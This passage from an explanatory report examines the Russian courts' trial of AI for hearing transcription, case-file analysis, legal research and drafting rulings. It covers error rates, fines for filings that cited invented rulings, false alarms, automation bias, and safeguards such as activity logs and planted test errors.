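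More often, the software supplied words for speech that even trained listeners could not make out. CrisperWhisper did this in 57 of 69 such passages and left out the speech in the other 12 without marking a gap. A careful secretary would write "inaudible" in all 69 places, and the judge could then ask the witness to repeat the answer if the hearing was still going on. Overlapping speech creates the same risk, since a fluent transcript of one voice does not show that someone else was objecting at the time.

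Some systems can highlight words that the model rated as improbable, so a secretary could check those first. In tests by Bondarenko and colleagues, highlighting about 5% of the words caught 35% of the wrong ones. The other 65% of wrong words would not be highlighted, and the method cannot mark a missing word, such as a dropped "not".

### Choices for the courts

A court must first decide whether to keep the full transcript or only a condensed record. A full transcript is long, but anyone can compare a passage with the audio. Errors tend to appear as nonsense sentences or missing speech. In the test by Harrington and colleagues, the recogniser once skipped 11 seconds of speech, about 50 words. A simple program could find such gaps by comparing the transcript's timestamps with the audio.

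A condensed record is easier to use than a full transcript and closer to what Russian law requires. But a language model may turn a nonsensical sentence in the transcript into a sensible one, removing the clue that something went wrong. The signs of failure are testimony in the record that the transcript does not support, and requests or objections that the parties remember but the record omits. It is safest to keep both the transcript and the record, and to link each statement in the record to its place in the transcript.

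The audio matters because the transcript may be wrong. The New Law Journal reported that the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, asked for courts there to keep the recordings so that people can check accuracy. Recordings are of little use if a party has to listen to five hours to find one answer, but even an imperfect transcript makes them easier to search. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), a test on an audio archive, concluded that several systems were probably accurate enough for this purpose. A lawyer could search the text for a word, jump to that point and listen. The audio does not work as a safeguard if files are missing or if judges reject remarks on the record without listening to the relevant passage.

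Finally, someone has to correct the text. The secretary who sat through the hearing knows who spoke and can recognise the names, while a typist in a central office has only the recording. Both are likely to miss errors, because reading a transcript while listening affects what a person hears. Harrington and colleagues missed several errors in their first rounds of checking, despite extensive phonetic training. In an earlier pilot study they cite, fewer than half the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns.

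Training might help, but it is unclear how much Russian court staff get. Krasnov says judges must take it, but judges don't do most of the correcting. AI Atlas' *Russia's AI Integration in Criminal Justice*, an Oxford University reference page, lists no mandatory or systematic training for users of AI in Russian criminal justice, though the page may predate Krasnov's statement.

It would be a warning sign if secretaries approved the transcript of an hour of audio within a few minutes, or if transcripts of poor recordings had as few corrections as those of good ones. A low number of remarks from the parties could mean that the records are accurate or that nobody compared them with the audio. To find out which, a court could have a second person transcribe random passages of the audio without seeing the machine's version, and count the errors that remain in the signed record.

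## Analysing case files and finding errors

Krasnov's October list of tasks on trial included finding contradictions and errors in court documents. That phrase covers two of the four jobs described in official statements: summarising a case file, finding documents in it that contradict each other, checking a draft ruling against the Supreme Court's legal positions, and searching thousands of rulings for regions that apply the same rule differently. A tool can be good at one of these and poor at another, so a single accuracy figure for "document analysis" would mean little.

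It is unclear which of these jobs judges already use AI for. Krasnov's remarks in Российская газета imply that case analysis and checks of rulings have begun, but according to РАПСИ, Kunev still described the tool for large files in the future tense at the end of October. The technology site iXBT.com wrote in September that the court had not disclosed which tasks the four language models were already used for.

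### Four jobs and their errors

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a file | All documents in one case | A short account of the facts and each side's arguments | A false statement, an argument under the wrong party's name, an important point left out |
| Finding contradictions | The same documents | Pairs of passages that conflict | A missed conflict, or a reported one with an innocent explanation |
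| Checking a draft ruling | The draft and the Supreme Court's legal positions | Places where the draft departs from a position | A missed departure, or a flag on a sound passage |
| Comparing regions | Many rulings on the same rule | Regions whose courts apply the rule differently | A missed difference, or one that comes from the cases and not from the courts |

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice in a summary. A judge can check a statement by opening the document it cites, but nothing in the summary points to an argument the model left out. In civil cases, a Russian judge must explain in the ruling why the court rejected a party's arguments. If the summary omits an argument, the ruling can fail to address it, giving the party a reason to appeal. The parties would probably spot omissions quickly if they could read the summary, but РАПСИ's reports on Kunev's speech do not mention showing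 it to them.

Finding contradictions gets harder as the file grows. A file of 200 documents has 19,900 possible pairs, so a tool would normally extract dates, sums and names from each document and compare only those that concern the same event. It can still report a conflict where there is none. For example, two documents may give different deadlines because the parties later signed an extension. Similarly, if the speech recogniser drops a "not" from a hearing record, a witness who said the same thing twice will seem to have changed her story.

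The Concept also includes plans for AI to analyse evidence, Ананьева reports. This could mean only listing which documents support which claim. But if it means suggesting which of two witnesses is more credible, it comes close to weighing the evidence, which Krasnov has said a human will do.

Kunev set two requirements for draft rulings. The case file must support every circumstance in the draft, and every legal reference must be genuine and applicable. Comparing a draft with the Supreme Court's legal positions addresses only the second requirement, so a draft can follow those positions perfectly and still award the wrong sum. The comparison can also flag a draft in which the judge departed from a position for a good reason, for instance because the facts differ.

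### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Checking a draft and answering a judge's legal question both depend on finding the right legal position. The courts' tools probably use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds relevant documents and the model answers from them.

In a hypothetical case, a debt collection company sues a borrower on 1 March 2026 over 36 unpaid instalments of 10,000 roubles each, due on the 15th of every month from January 2022 to December 2024. The borrower asks the court to apply the general three-year limitation period. The judge asks the tool whether that period runs separately for each instalment or only from the end of the loan.

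1. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the Supreme Court's documents into passages of a few paragraphs. It converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When the judge's question arrives, the program converts it into numbers in the same way.
3. The program picks out the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, perhaps the best five. Many systems also search for exact words, which helps with article numbers and names.
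4. The program gives the model the question and the five passages, with an instruction to answer only from them and to cite them.
5. The model writes that the period runs separately for each instalment. It cites a 2015 resolution on limitation periods by the Supreme Court's Plenum, the assembly of its judges.
6. The judge opens the cited paragraph and checks that it supports the answer.

On that answer, the 14 instalments due before March 2023 are out of time, and the claim shrinks from 360,000 to 220,000 roubles.

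### Where the method fails

The search can return the wrong document. A ruling about a loan repayable in one lump sum uses nearly the same words as one about a loan repayable in instalments, but the limitation period for a lump-sum loan starts from a single date. If the model bases its answer on that ruling, it will wrongly treat all 36 instalments as in time and overstate the borrower's debt by 140,000 roubles. The citation is real, so the judge will notice the mistake only by reading the facts of the cited case.

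In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025), Markus Reuter and colleagues found that search programs often took passages from the wrong document when searching large collections of similarly worded legal texts. Adding a short summary of the source document to each passage greatly reduced the problem. Russian rulings follow standard forms and repeat the same phrases, so the courts' tools could well need a similar fix.

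The document can also be out of date. The 2015 resolution replaced one from 2001, but many older rulings quote the earlier text, so removing the old resolution from the store does not remove those quotations. An outdated passage looks as official as a current one, and checking that it exists and is quoted accurately will not reveal the problem. The tool needs a record of which positions are still valid, and someone has to keep it up to date.

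Sometimes the search finds the right document but the model misreads it. Under the same 2015 resolution, the limitation period does not run while a court is dealing with an application for a payment order. If the debt collector had obtained an order and the borrower had it cancelled, the claim for some of the older instalments could still be in time. A model that applies the general rule and overlooks this exception gives an answer that seems well supported. The judge has to know the file and read beyond the quoted sentence to catch the mistake.

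Finally, the model can invent a citation despite the instruction to use only the passages supplied. This is the easiest failure to catch automatically, because a program can check each case number in an answer against the store and reject the answer if any number is missing from it.

### The claim that court AI will not hallucinate

РАПСИ opened one of its reports on Kunev's October speech by stating that AI in the courts will not hallucinate. That is the agency's paraphrase, and Kunev's quoted words are much more cautious. He said that a neural network is not a search engine and that when it finds no answer, "it makes one up". He added that his centre had allowed for this risk from the start because such an error can have such serious consequences in court.

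Kunev was right about the risk, but a language model can also add a false detail to a correct source, because it composes its answer in the same way whether or not the search has found the right document.

His safeguards would reduce the problem. He wants the tools to work from verified Supreme Court decisions that have taken effect, and he wants checks that a cited document exists, contains what the answer attributes to it and fits the question. Software can check almost perfectly that a document exists. It can also compare a quotation with the original word for word, although a paraphrase is harder to verify. Deciding whether a real and accurately quoted ruling fits the case requires legal judgement. In an article for ГАРАНТ, the tax consultant Igor Pegov similarly warns people who use AI to prepare tax disputes that checking a ruling's number and date is not enough.

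A store that holds only Supreme Court decisions also has gaps, since many questions depend on the wording of a statute or on a point the court has never decided. In those cases, a well-designed tool would report that it found nothing, but Kunev's description of neural networks suggests that it is hard to make a model do this reliably.

### Measured error rates

Neither the Supreme Court nor the Judicial Department has published an error rate for the language models. The available measurements cover commercial tools for American lawyers.

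In the best-known test, from 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 legal questions to three research tools that use retrieval. Their paper, *Hallucination-Free?*, counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%. GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, hallucinated in 43%, so retrieval reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

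LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but an answer can be wrong even when its linked citation is genuine. In one example from the test, Lexis+ AI presented an abortion-law standard as valid although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. Kunev's check that a document exists would not have caught this error.

Tests from 2025 gave better results. In February the testing company Vals AI compared legal tools with lawyers on several tasks, including some close to the work planned for Russian judges:

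| Task | Best AI tool | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 94.8% | 70.1% |
| Summarising documents | 77.2% | 50.3% |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% |

The companies could withdraw their tools before publication, so the published results probably overstate how well such tools perform. In October 2025 Vals AI tested legal research with 200 questions on American law. Three specialised tools and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, while the lawyers scored 69%.

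Another 2025 study, *AI-Powered Lawyering* by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, randomly assigned law students to work with different tools. Those who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI. Those who used o1-preview, an OpenAI model without a legal database, produced more. The results are good evidence for Kunev's choice of official sources, and they also show that people without AI sometimes get citations wrong.

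Language models have improved considerably since these tests, so a good tool today probably has a lower error rate than those measured in 2024. But all the tests used English and mainly American law. A model may know less about Russian law, and Russian-made models may perform differently from those tested. Even a low error rate matters in daily use. If 5% of answers were wrong, a judge who asked ten questions a day would get a wrong answer every two days on average.

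### Invented rulings in Russian courts

Parties to Russian court cases have already filed documents that cite invented rulings. The Intellectual Property Court fined an entrepreneur from Votkinsk 5,000 roubles in August 2026, the business news agency ПРАЙМ reported. The entrepreneur's appeal contained 12 references to case law. Some of the rulings did not exist, and others did not contain the conclusions attributed to them. One reference was to a supposed legal position of the Supreme Court. The entrepreneur's representative called the mistakes technical and said that using AI did not show disrespect for the court.

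Companies have paid more. Российская газета described two fines in October:

- A company called ЦСС had to pay 50,000 roubles for an appeal that cited the highest courts. Some of the rulings did not exist, and the appeal misquoted others. The court called this an attempt to influence it with the "non-existent authority" of a higher court.
- The commercial court in Vologda fined the company СтройАктив 30,000 roubles. It could not find four rulings that the company attributed to the appeal court for the north-west. The company told the court that it had copied them from the internet, but could not name the source.

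The newspaper writes that both companies blamed AI, which does not quite match СтройАктив's explanation to the court. In November RuNews24.ru reported that a company in Novosibirsk had been fined 50,000 roubles, apparently in a separate case.

The courts hold whoever files a document responsible for its contents, however it was produced. They fined the parties rather than their lawyers, partly because the maximum fine for a representative is 5,000 roubles. The Supreme Court has also advised lawyers to check documents after using AI. According to Ведомости, it did so in September after a representative cited a court clarification that AI had generated.

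Коммерсантъ reported in July that the number of cases with AI errors had risen to 827 a year worldwide, and that courts had imposed fines totalling more than $1.6 million. Some of the errors were in documents from prosecutors and judges. These figures cover only discovered errors.

The Russian fines don't show how accurate the courts' own tools are, because the parties prepared these documents themselves. The court in Vologda identified invented rulings by searching the commercial courts' public database and finding nothing under the numbers given. An ordinary program could run the same search on every document that a party files electronically. It would work less well for rulings from the courts of general jurisdiction, which publish less completely, so a ruling missing from their records may still be real. The search would also miss the misquoted rulings in the ЦСС appeal, because their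 numbers are genuine.

If a party cites an invented ruling, the AI summary a judge reads may repeat the false citation, which looks more trustworthy there than in the party's own document. A summary tool should therefore look up every ruling the parties cite and mark those it cannot find.

### False alarms

A tool that checks draft rulings for errors can miss errors or flag sound drafts. The effect of false alarms is easy to underestimate because most drafts are sound.

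Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and the checker catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound drafts. It would correctly flag 40 drafts, miss 10 and raise 95 false alarms. Only about 30% of the 135 flags the judge sees would be right.

A justice of the peace with the average load of 490 cases a month would get through 1,000 drafts in about two months. The judge would see roughly three flags a day, one of them correct. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, that is half an hour a day, the time the average justice now has for one and a half cases. Over the two months, checking flags would take 22.5 hours, nearly 16 of them spent on drafts with no error.

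This may still be worthwhile. Rereading all 1,000 drafts for five minutes each would take 83 hours, and a tired reader would miss errors too. But the benefit depends on the judge taking the flags seriously after many of them have turned out to be wrong. If the judge dismisses half of the correct flags without checking them, the parties receive 30 faulty rulings instead of 10. Unflagged drafts can also be wrong, and 10 of the 865 contain a serious error.

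The developers can make the checker stricter about what it flags, which reduces false alarms but misses more errors. The share of faulty drafts matters as well:

| Illustration, per 1,000 drafts | Flags | Correct flags | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 errors; checker catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 135 | 40 (30%) | 10 |
| 50 errors; checker catches 60%, wrongly flags 2% | 49 | 30 (61%) | 20 |
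| 10 errors; checker catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 107 | 8 (7%) | 2 |

With only 10 faulty drafts, more than nine in ten flags are false, even though the checker is as good as in the first row. A court might therefore reasonably choose different settings for simple payment orders and contested cases. It also helps to show each flagged passage next to the legal position it seems to contradict, so that the judge can dismiss an obvious false alarm in less than a minute.

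Ананьева reports that the Concept sets a target of cutting reversals and complaints by 15–20% by 2030. A good checker could help meet it. But if appeal judges use the same checker, they may miss the same errors as the lower court, and reversals would then fall even though the rulings had not improved.

### Comparing regions

Krasnov hopes AI will find regional differences between cases with similar circumstances, Российская газета reported. AI has a clear advantage over people here, because no team of court staff could read millions of rulings.

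The difficult part is establishing that the circumstances are similar. Russian courts can reduce a contractual penalty that is clearly out of proportion to the harm. Suppose courts in each of two regions do so in 80% of consumer cases and 30% of business cases. Consumer cases make up 80 of every 100 in the first region and 20 in the second, and the rest are business cases. Courts in the first region then reduce the penalty in 70 of every 100 cases and courts in the second in 40, even though both apply the rule in the same way.

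To avoid this mistake, the tool has to compare similar cases, so a language model must read each ruling and record the parties, the size of the penalty and the judge's reasons. If it misreads one ruling in twenty at random, the comparison may still be sound, because random mistakes partly cancel out over many rulings. Systematic mistakes can distort the comparison however many rulings are included. For example, if courts in one region write shorter rulings, the model may miss facts more often there and report a difference in writing style as a difference in law. Even a model that made no mistakes could not recover facts that the judge left out, and busy courts often give brief, standard reasons.

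A real difference between regions does not show which one is right. The majority may be wrong, and a small region may have been the first to follow a new legal position. The Supreme Court's staff would therefore need to read a sample of rulings from both sides before the court issued a clarification. They would have more time for this than a judge with 23 cases a day, but a mistaken clarification would affect more people than a mistaken ruling, because lower courts across the country would be expected to follow it. Greater uniformity also raises a separate question about judges' independence.

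## Drafting documents while the judge decides

The Supreme Court also wants AI to draft the documents that judges sign. Ananyeva reports that such drafts could make up 30–50% of all procedural documents by 2030. Whether judges still decide the cases depends on what they do with each draft before signing it.

### The rule against delegation

Krasnov says in Коммерсантъ that AI should "save the judge's time, not replace judicial discretion". If AI proposes a legal position and cites case law for it, the judge still has to find any errors and independently assess whether the proposal is sound, according to the state news channel Вести.

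The formula restates existing law. Under the Constitution, only courts administer justice (Article 118), and judges are independent and subject only to the Constitution and federal law (Article 120). The procedural codes add that judges weigh the evidence by their own inner conviction and no evidence has a value fixed in advance. A reasoned judgment must explain why the judge accepted some evidence and rejected the rest. In criminal cases, only the judges hearing the case may be in the deliberation room while they decide. A judge who signed an AI's assessment of the evidence without forming their own view would break these rules.

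The codes let a judge's assistant prepare draft rulings but forbid the assistant to administer justice. If courts treat AI drafts the same way, they don't have to wait for parliament to change the law. But a judge can ask a human assistant which documents they read, and the assistant, unlike an AI system, can be fired for lying. The codes also set no minimum for how carefully a judge must read a draft, and a signed ruling doesn't show whether the judge studied the draft.

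Russian lawyers disagree about how much the ban on delegation covers. Burdina and Kornev (2024), of the Russian State University of Justice, which trains judges, argue in *Technologies Versus Justice* that the ban follows from the nature of judging. They say a judge has to understand the purpose of a rule and the facts of a case, and that AI only simulates such understanding. They conclude that AI should not make even the simplest decision.

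Viktor Momotov, then chair of the Council of Judges, set a different limit in a March 2023 speech in Delhi, which Burdina and Kornev cite. He argued that AI could be used for undisputed debt claims because deciding them is "largely technical". The practical disagreement is therefore about how much judgment a routine document requires.

### From a summons to a contested judgment

| Document | What the judge decides in it | What a wrong draft can do |
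|---|---|---|
| Summons | Almost nothing beyond the date and who must attend | Send a party to the wrong place or on the wrong day |
| Scheduling order | Deadlines, and which facts each side has to prove | Leave one side too little time to prepare |
| Payment order | Whether the documents show the debt, and whether there is any sign of a dispute | Make someone pay the wrong sum, or another person's debt |
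| Fine | Whether the person committed the offence, and how much to pay | Punish an innocent person, or ignore reasons for a lower fine |
| Reasons of a contested judgment | Which evidence to believe, what the law means and who wins | Make a conclusion that nobody examined look well reasoned |

The documents at the top of the table need little or no AI. An ordinary program can fill in a summons from the court's calendar, and a mistake in it usually becomes apparent when someone fails to appear. If a court hears a civil case without properly notifying a party, the appeal court has to overturn the judgment.

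The risk depends on how much the judge has to decide in a document, how many such documents are issued, and who checks them. A contested judgment requires the judge to decide the most, but both parties know the facts and the losing side has a reason to look for errors. A payment order requires much less, but judges issue far more of them and the debtor takes no part beforehand. A debtor who never receives the letter may learn of the order only when the bank takes the money.

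Such undefended cases can contain many errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in Los Angeles in which companies that buy old debts had won because the debtor did not respond. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented any judgment, for example because the company had sued too late or had not proved that it owned the debt. In 10% the court should have awarded less, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected before judgment.

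Court staff there have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers drew 92 of the cases at random from requests for judgment. The court had granted all 92, including six with a defect serious enough to block the judgment.

These rates don't carry over directly to Russia. A Russian court applies the limitation period only if a party asks for it, so it can still issue a payment order for an old debt. But a wrong sum or a missing document matters in both countries. If 4% of applications had a fatal defect, a justice of the peace who handled 18 applications a day would see about 15 defective ones a month. The work may be technical, as Momotov says, but people still make mistakes in it when they don't have enough time.

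In contested civil cases, justices of the peace don't have to write out their reasons unless a party asks for them in time. AI could make it easy enough to write reasons in every case, which would help the losing party decide whether to appeal. But the reasons would be of little use if the model made them up after the judge had decided on other grounds.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research on automated systems has found that users act on wrong advice and overlook problems the system failed to flag. A judge reviewing a draft payment order might sign for the wrong sum or, because the draft doesn't mention it, miss a letter in the file disputing the debt. The bias appears to be stronger or weaker depending on the task, the design of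 the screen and whether users are held responsible for their mistakes.

Anchoring is the pull that a first number or suggestion has on later judgments, even if it is irrelevant. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 US magistrate judges as evidence that anchoring affects judges too. In the 2001 study, Chris Guthrie and colleagues asked the judges how much a badly injured plaintiff should receive. Some of them first had to rule on a meritless argument that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000.

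A draft can have the same effect on a fine. Suppose the law allows a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 roubles, and a judge working alone would choose 12,000. The draft proposes 20,000, and the judge lowers it to 18,000. The judge has used discretion, but the person still pays 6,000 roubles more than without the draft.

The University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) describes anchoring among prosecutors in Shanghai, who use AI to recommend sentences. Once they have seen the AI's recommendation, they find it hard to depart from it. Judges accepted 75.8% of the recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. The higher rate could mean that the AI improved the recommendations, that prosecutors used it in easier cases, or that judges deferred to it.

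A well-written draft is harder to doubt. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test in which language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examiners thought the models' judgments looked legally valid at first glance, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions because the models cited statutes that did not exist or applied real ones to the wrong point. Newer models may well do better. PYMNTS reported that two judges in the United States acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft court orders that contained errors.

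### Experiments with lawyers and judges

After their audit, Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for checking debt cases and tested it on 66 law students. Each student had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen group saw the assistant's answer on every legal requirement, along with quotes from the file, and the others worked without the assistant.

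Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took 25.9% less time. The table gives the share of correct answers for the five requirements on which unaided students made the most errors:

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and suing in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
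| Amount of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Proof of who owns the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Sum requested matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% |

The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for one fact. Most of the improvement came from the AI, since students who used it did only slightly better than the AI alone (last column), and slightly worse on the last requirement. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

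Of the available tests, this one is closest to drafting Russian payment orders, and its results are encouraging. But the students had more than twice as long per case as the court's staff. They also saw a separate answer with evidence for each requirement, whereas someone who receives a finished order has to work out what was checked.

In a much larger experiment, described in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 working trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that uses Pakistani case law and statutes, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The third took the general course without receiving JudgeGPT.

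Training judges on the tool itself quadrupled its use compared with the general course. A district with a typical share of these judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and writing quality rose slightly, based on a language model's ratings that experts had validated. The researchers helped develop JudgeGPT, so they had an interest in its success, but they registered their analysis plan in advance.

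The training also led judges to use AI more for improving and summarising text, and less for generating whole documents or answering open legal questions, where answers are harder to verify. This shift fits poorly with the Concept's target, which rewards courts for generating more drafts.

Neither experiment measured how often judges sign a draft that contains an error, which is the figure the Russian courts most need. The courts cannot rely on a falling appeal rate instead, because many errors are never appealed.

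### How a model's rulings differ from judges'

Even a draft without factual errors may lead a judge to a different result from the one the judge would have reached alone. In *Judge AI* (2026, first circulated in January 2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Across four versions of the case, the defendant either regretted the war or mocked the tribunal, and an earlier ruling supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. The model decided each version 25 times.

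GPT-4o largely followed the earlier ruling and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did the opposite. When the earlier ruling supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, the model upheld the conviction all 25 times, but only 40% of the judges did. Law students who had taken part in a similar experiment behaved much like the model. In their working paper of January 2025, Posner and Saran called GPT-4o "a formalist judge, not a human judge". Instructing it to act more like a human judge did not change this.

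The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Reasons can be legally correct and still leave out something that affected the decision, so they may not show whether a draft influenced a ruling.

A second experiment used a more ordinary case, a car accident. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-5 which of two states' laws applied, where one state capped damages and the other did not. The model chose the legally correct state's law every time, while 61 federal judges had done so in 52% of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, and only some older models did slightly worse than the judges.

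These results weaken the argument that AI cannot apply the law, at least for cases with settled facts and a full set of documents. They don't show that a model should decide cases. Posner and Saran point out that some of the judges applied a flexible legal test and may have used that flexibility. They also note an old view among legal scholars that such departures help the law develop and keep public support.

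For Russia, formalist drafts would suit the Supreme Court's aim of making similar cases end in similar ways. They would be less suitable for decisions on fines and contractual penalties, where judges are legally supposed to consider the particular person or business. This assumes that the models used in Russian courts behave like the American ones. Models can also give inconsistent answers to the same legal dispute. In 2025 Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme found that some did so in up to half of cases, so two judges with identical files could start from opposite drafts.

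### Relief for judges or a faster rubber stamp

Supporters of AI drafts can argue that current court practice already falls well short of a judge thinking through each case. Krasnov has complained of rubber-stamped detention rulings, and in 2016 the Supreme Court's Plenum told courts not to carry evidence over from the indictment into the judgment without regard to what happened at trial. A draft based on the hearing record would at least contain what the witnesses told the court. For simple documents, a tool could list each legal condition with the page that proves it, which could restore checks that busy judges skip. Krasnov also expects judges to spend the time they save on the evidence and circumstances of each case.

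Critics can reply that nothing guarantees judges more time for each case. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that judges in Shenzhen, where courts use an AI system, handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. A Russian justice with about 20 minutes per case could likewise be given more cases. Drafts could also hide copying. If the model works from the prosecutor's electronic indictment, it can reword the text so that a defence lawyer comparing the two documents finds no matching passages.

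The public may not object to courts drafting documents with AI if a judge makes the decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to rate the fairness of decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants rated an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human's. Overall, the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, it only shrank. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. A promise that the judge always decides can therefore reassure people even if the judge checks nothing.

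The evidence for using AI to help draft payment orders is stronger than the evidence for using it to help write the reasons for contested judgments. A judge can check whether a document proves a debt by reading the document. Contested judgments can depend on whether a witness is believable, which can't be verified on the page, and a model given only the transcript would have to assess this without seeing the witness.

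### Safeguards and how they fail

The software could require the judge to enter the outcome and the main reasons before it shows any draft text. Some judges already work in this order. Xavier Rodriguez, a US federal judge in Texas, told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that in areas he knows well he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided. In a survey of federal judges that Rodriguez co-wrote, only 1.8% used AI to draft documents filed in cases, according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen that systematically has the judge make an initial decision, the model write the reasoning and the judge revise it.

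Entering the outcome before the AI drafts the document protects the judge from the draft's influence, but not from that of an AI summary read earlier, which may already have shaped the decision. Leaving the writing to the AI also removes a check on the judge's reasoning. A judge who tries to explain a wrong decision sometimes finds that the argument doesn't hold, and changes the outcome. A language model can produce a smooth argument for either side, so the judge may never notice the problem. For a five-minute payment order, entering the outcome first could easily become a formality.

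If Kunev's planned log keeps both the draft and the signed version, the court can see what the judge changed and how long the draft was open. A 1,000-word draft takes four or five minutes to read, so a signature after 40 seconds shows that the judge did not read all of it.

A longer time is weaker evidence, because the judge may have left the draft open while doing something else. The number of edits is also ambiguous. A judge may change nothing because the draft is good or because they weren't paying attention, and judges who know that the court counts edits can make trivial ones. In the example of the fine, the log would show a correction even though the draft had raised the amount.

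Links to the case file and to case law let the judge check a statement in seconds, and the Los Angeles experiment suggests that this helps. But links help only if the judge opens them, and they don't reveal omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a judge can find those only by redoing the work.

Software can check some of the links, though not yet reliably. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct (F1 combines these two rates). Subtle errors were the hardest for all five models tested, although newer models may do better.

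The most direct test of a judge's attention is to put known errors into drafts and count how many the judge catches. Airport security does something similar when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The Russian State University of Justice already trains judges to look for errors in legal positions proposed by an AI system, Krasnov told Коммерсантъ. But judges in class know there are errors to find, while at work errors are rarer and a judge may have stopped looking.

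A month of testing would show little about any one justice, because each would see too few planted errors. If the court planted an error in one of every hundred drafts, a justice with 490 cases a month would see about five. A justice who caught four of them could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. A group of 20 such justices would see about 100 errors, and if they caught 80, the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%. The court would then know how well the group checks drafts, but not which justices sign without reading.

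The planted errors must also resemble real ones. If they are only wrong names and sums, judges will learn to look for those and may still miss an omitted objection. A planted error that a judge misses in a live case could cost someone money, so the software would have to prevent the judge from signing until the error is removed. Using copies of closed cases avoids that danger, but judges would then know they are taking a test.

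## Personal data, judicial independence and the parties' rights

Planting errors in AI drafts can show whether judges check them, but some objections to the trial would remain even if judges checked carefully. The people described in a case file have an interest in who can read it, and parties need a way to challenge a mistake that the judge missed. Judges may also hesitate to disagree with a tool that belongs to a higher court.

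### What a case file contains

Court files hold personal data about many people who never chose to go to court. A divorce file can hold the couple's salaries, their medical certificates and a psychologist's report on their child. A criminal file often includes phone records and the home addresses of witnesses.

Courts publish much less personal data than a case file contains. Under a 2008 law on access to information about the courts, they remove details such as addresses and passport numbers before putting a ruling online, and they don't publish rulings on adoption or sexual offences. But an AI tool that summarises a case has to work with the full file.

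The Law on Personal Data (No. 152-FZ) does little to prevent this. It normally requires consent to use health data, but makes an exception for the administration of justice. The same exception covers biometric data, meaning physical features used to identify someone, according to AI Atlas' *Russia* (2026). A court can therefore run a witness's testimony through speech recognition software without asking the witness, and could probably store a voice sample to help the software tell speakers apart.

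Courts in the Amur region, which was in the first stage of the trial, already use a system called NeuroMagis to process personal data, AI Atlas reports. It extracts information from offence reports, enters it into the court's online system and automatically verifies the person's identity. If it confuses two people with the same name and date of birth, the wrong one could be fined.

Article 16 of the same law restricts decisions with legal consequences that rest solely on automated processing. Such decisions generally require the person's written consent or a specific federal law, and the person has a right to an explanation and can object. A judge's signature probably means the article doesn't apply to a ruling, even if the judge signed after 40 seconds. The promise that a human always decides may therefore deprive people of the right to an explanation of what the software did.

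### Whether files leave the courts

The best argument for the Supreme Court's plan is that case data stay on the court's own servers. Secretaries, assistants and archivists already read case files, and software running on those servers gives no one outside the court access to them. It may also reduce leaks, because a judge who has no official tool may be tempted to paste a file into a public chatbot on their phone.

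Kunev's closed network fits this argument, as do the general rules for state information systems. AI Atlas explains that the equipment for these systems must be in Russia. A state system with a permanent internet connection must also use a government-approved hosting provider under Russian control.

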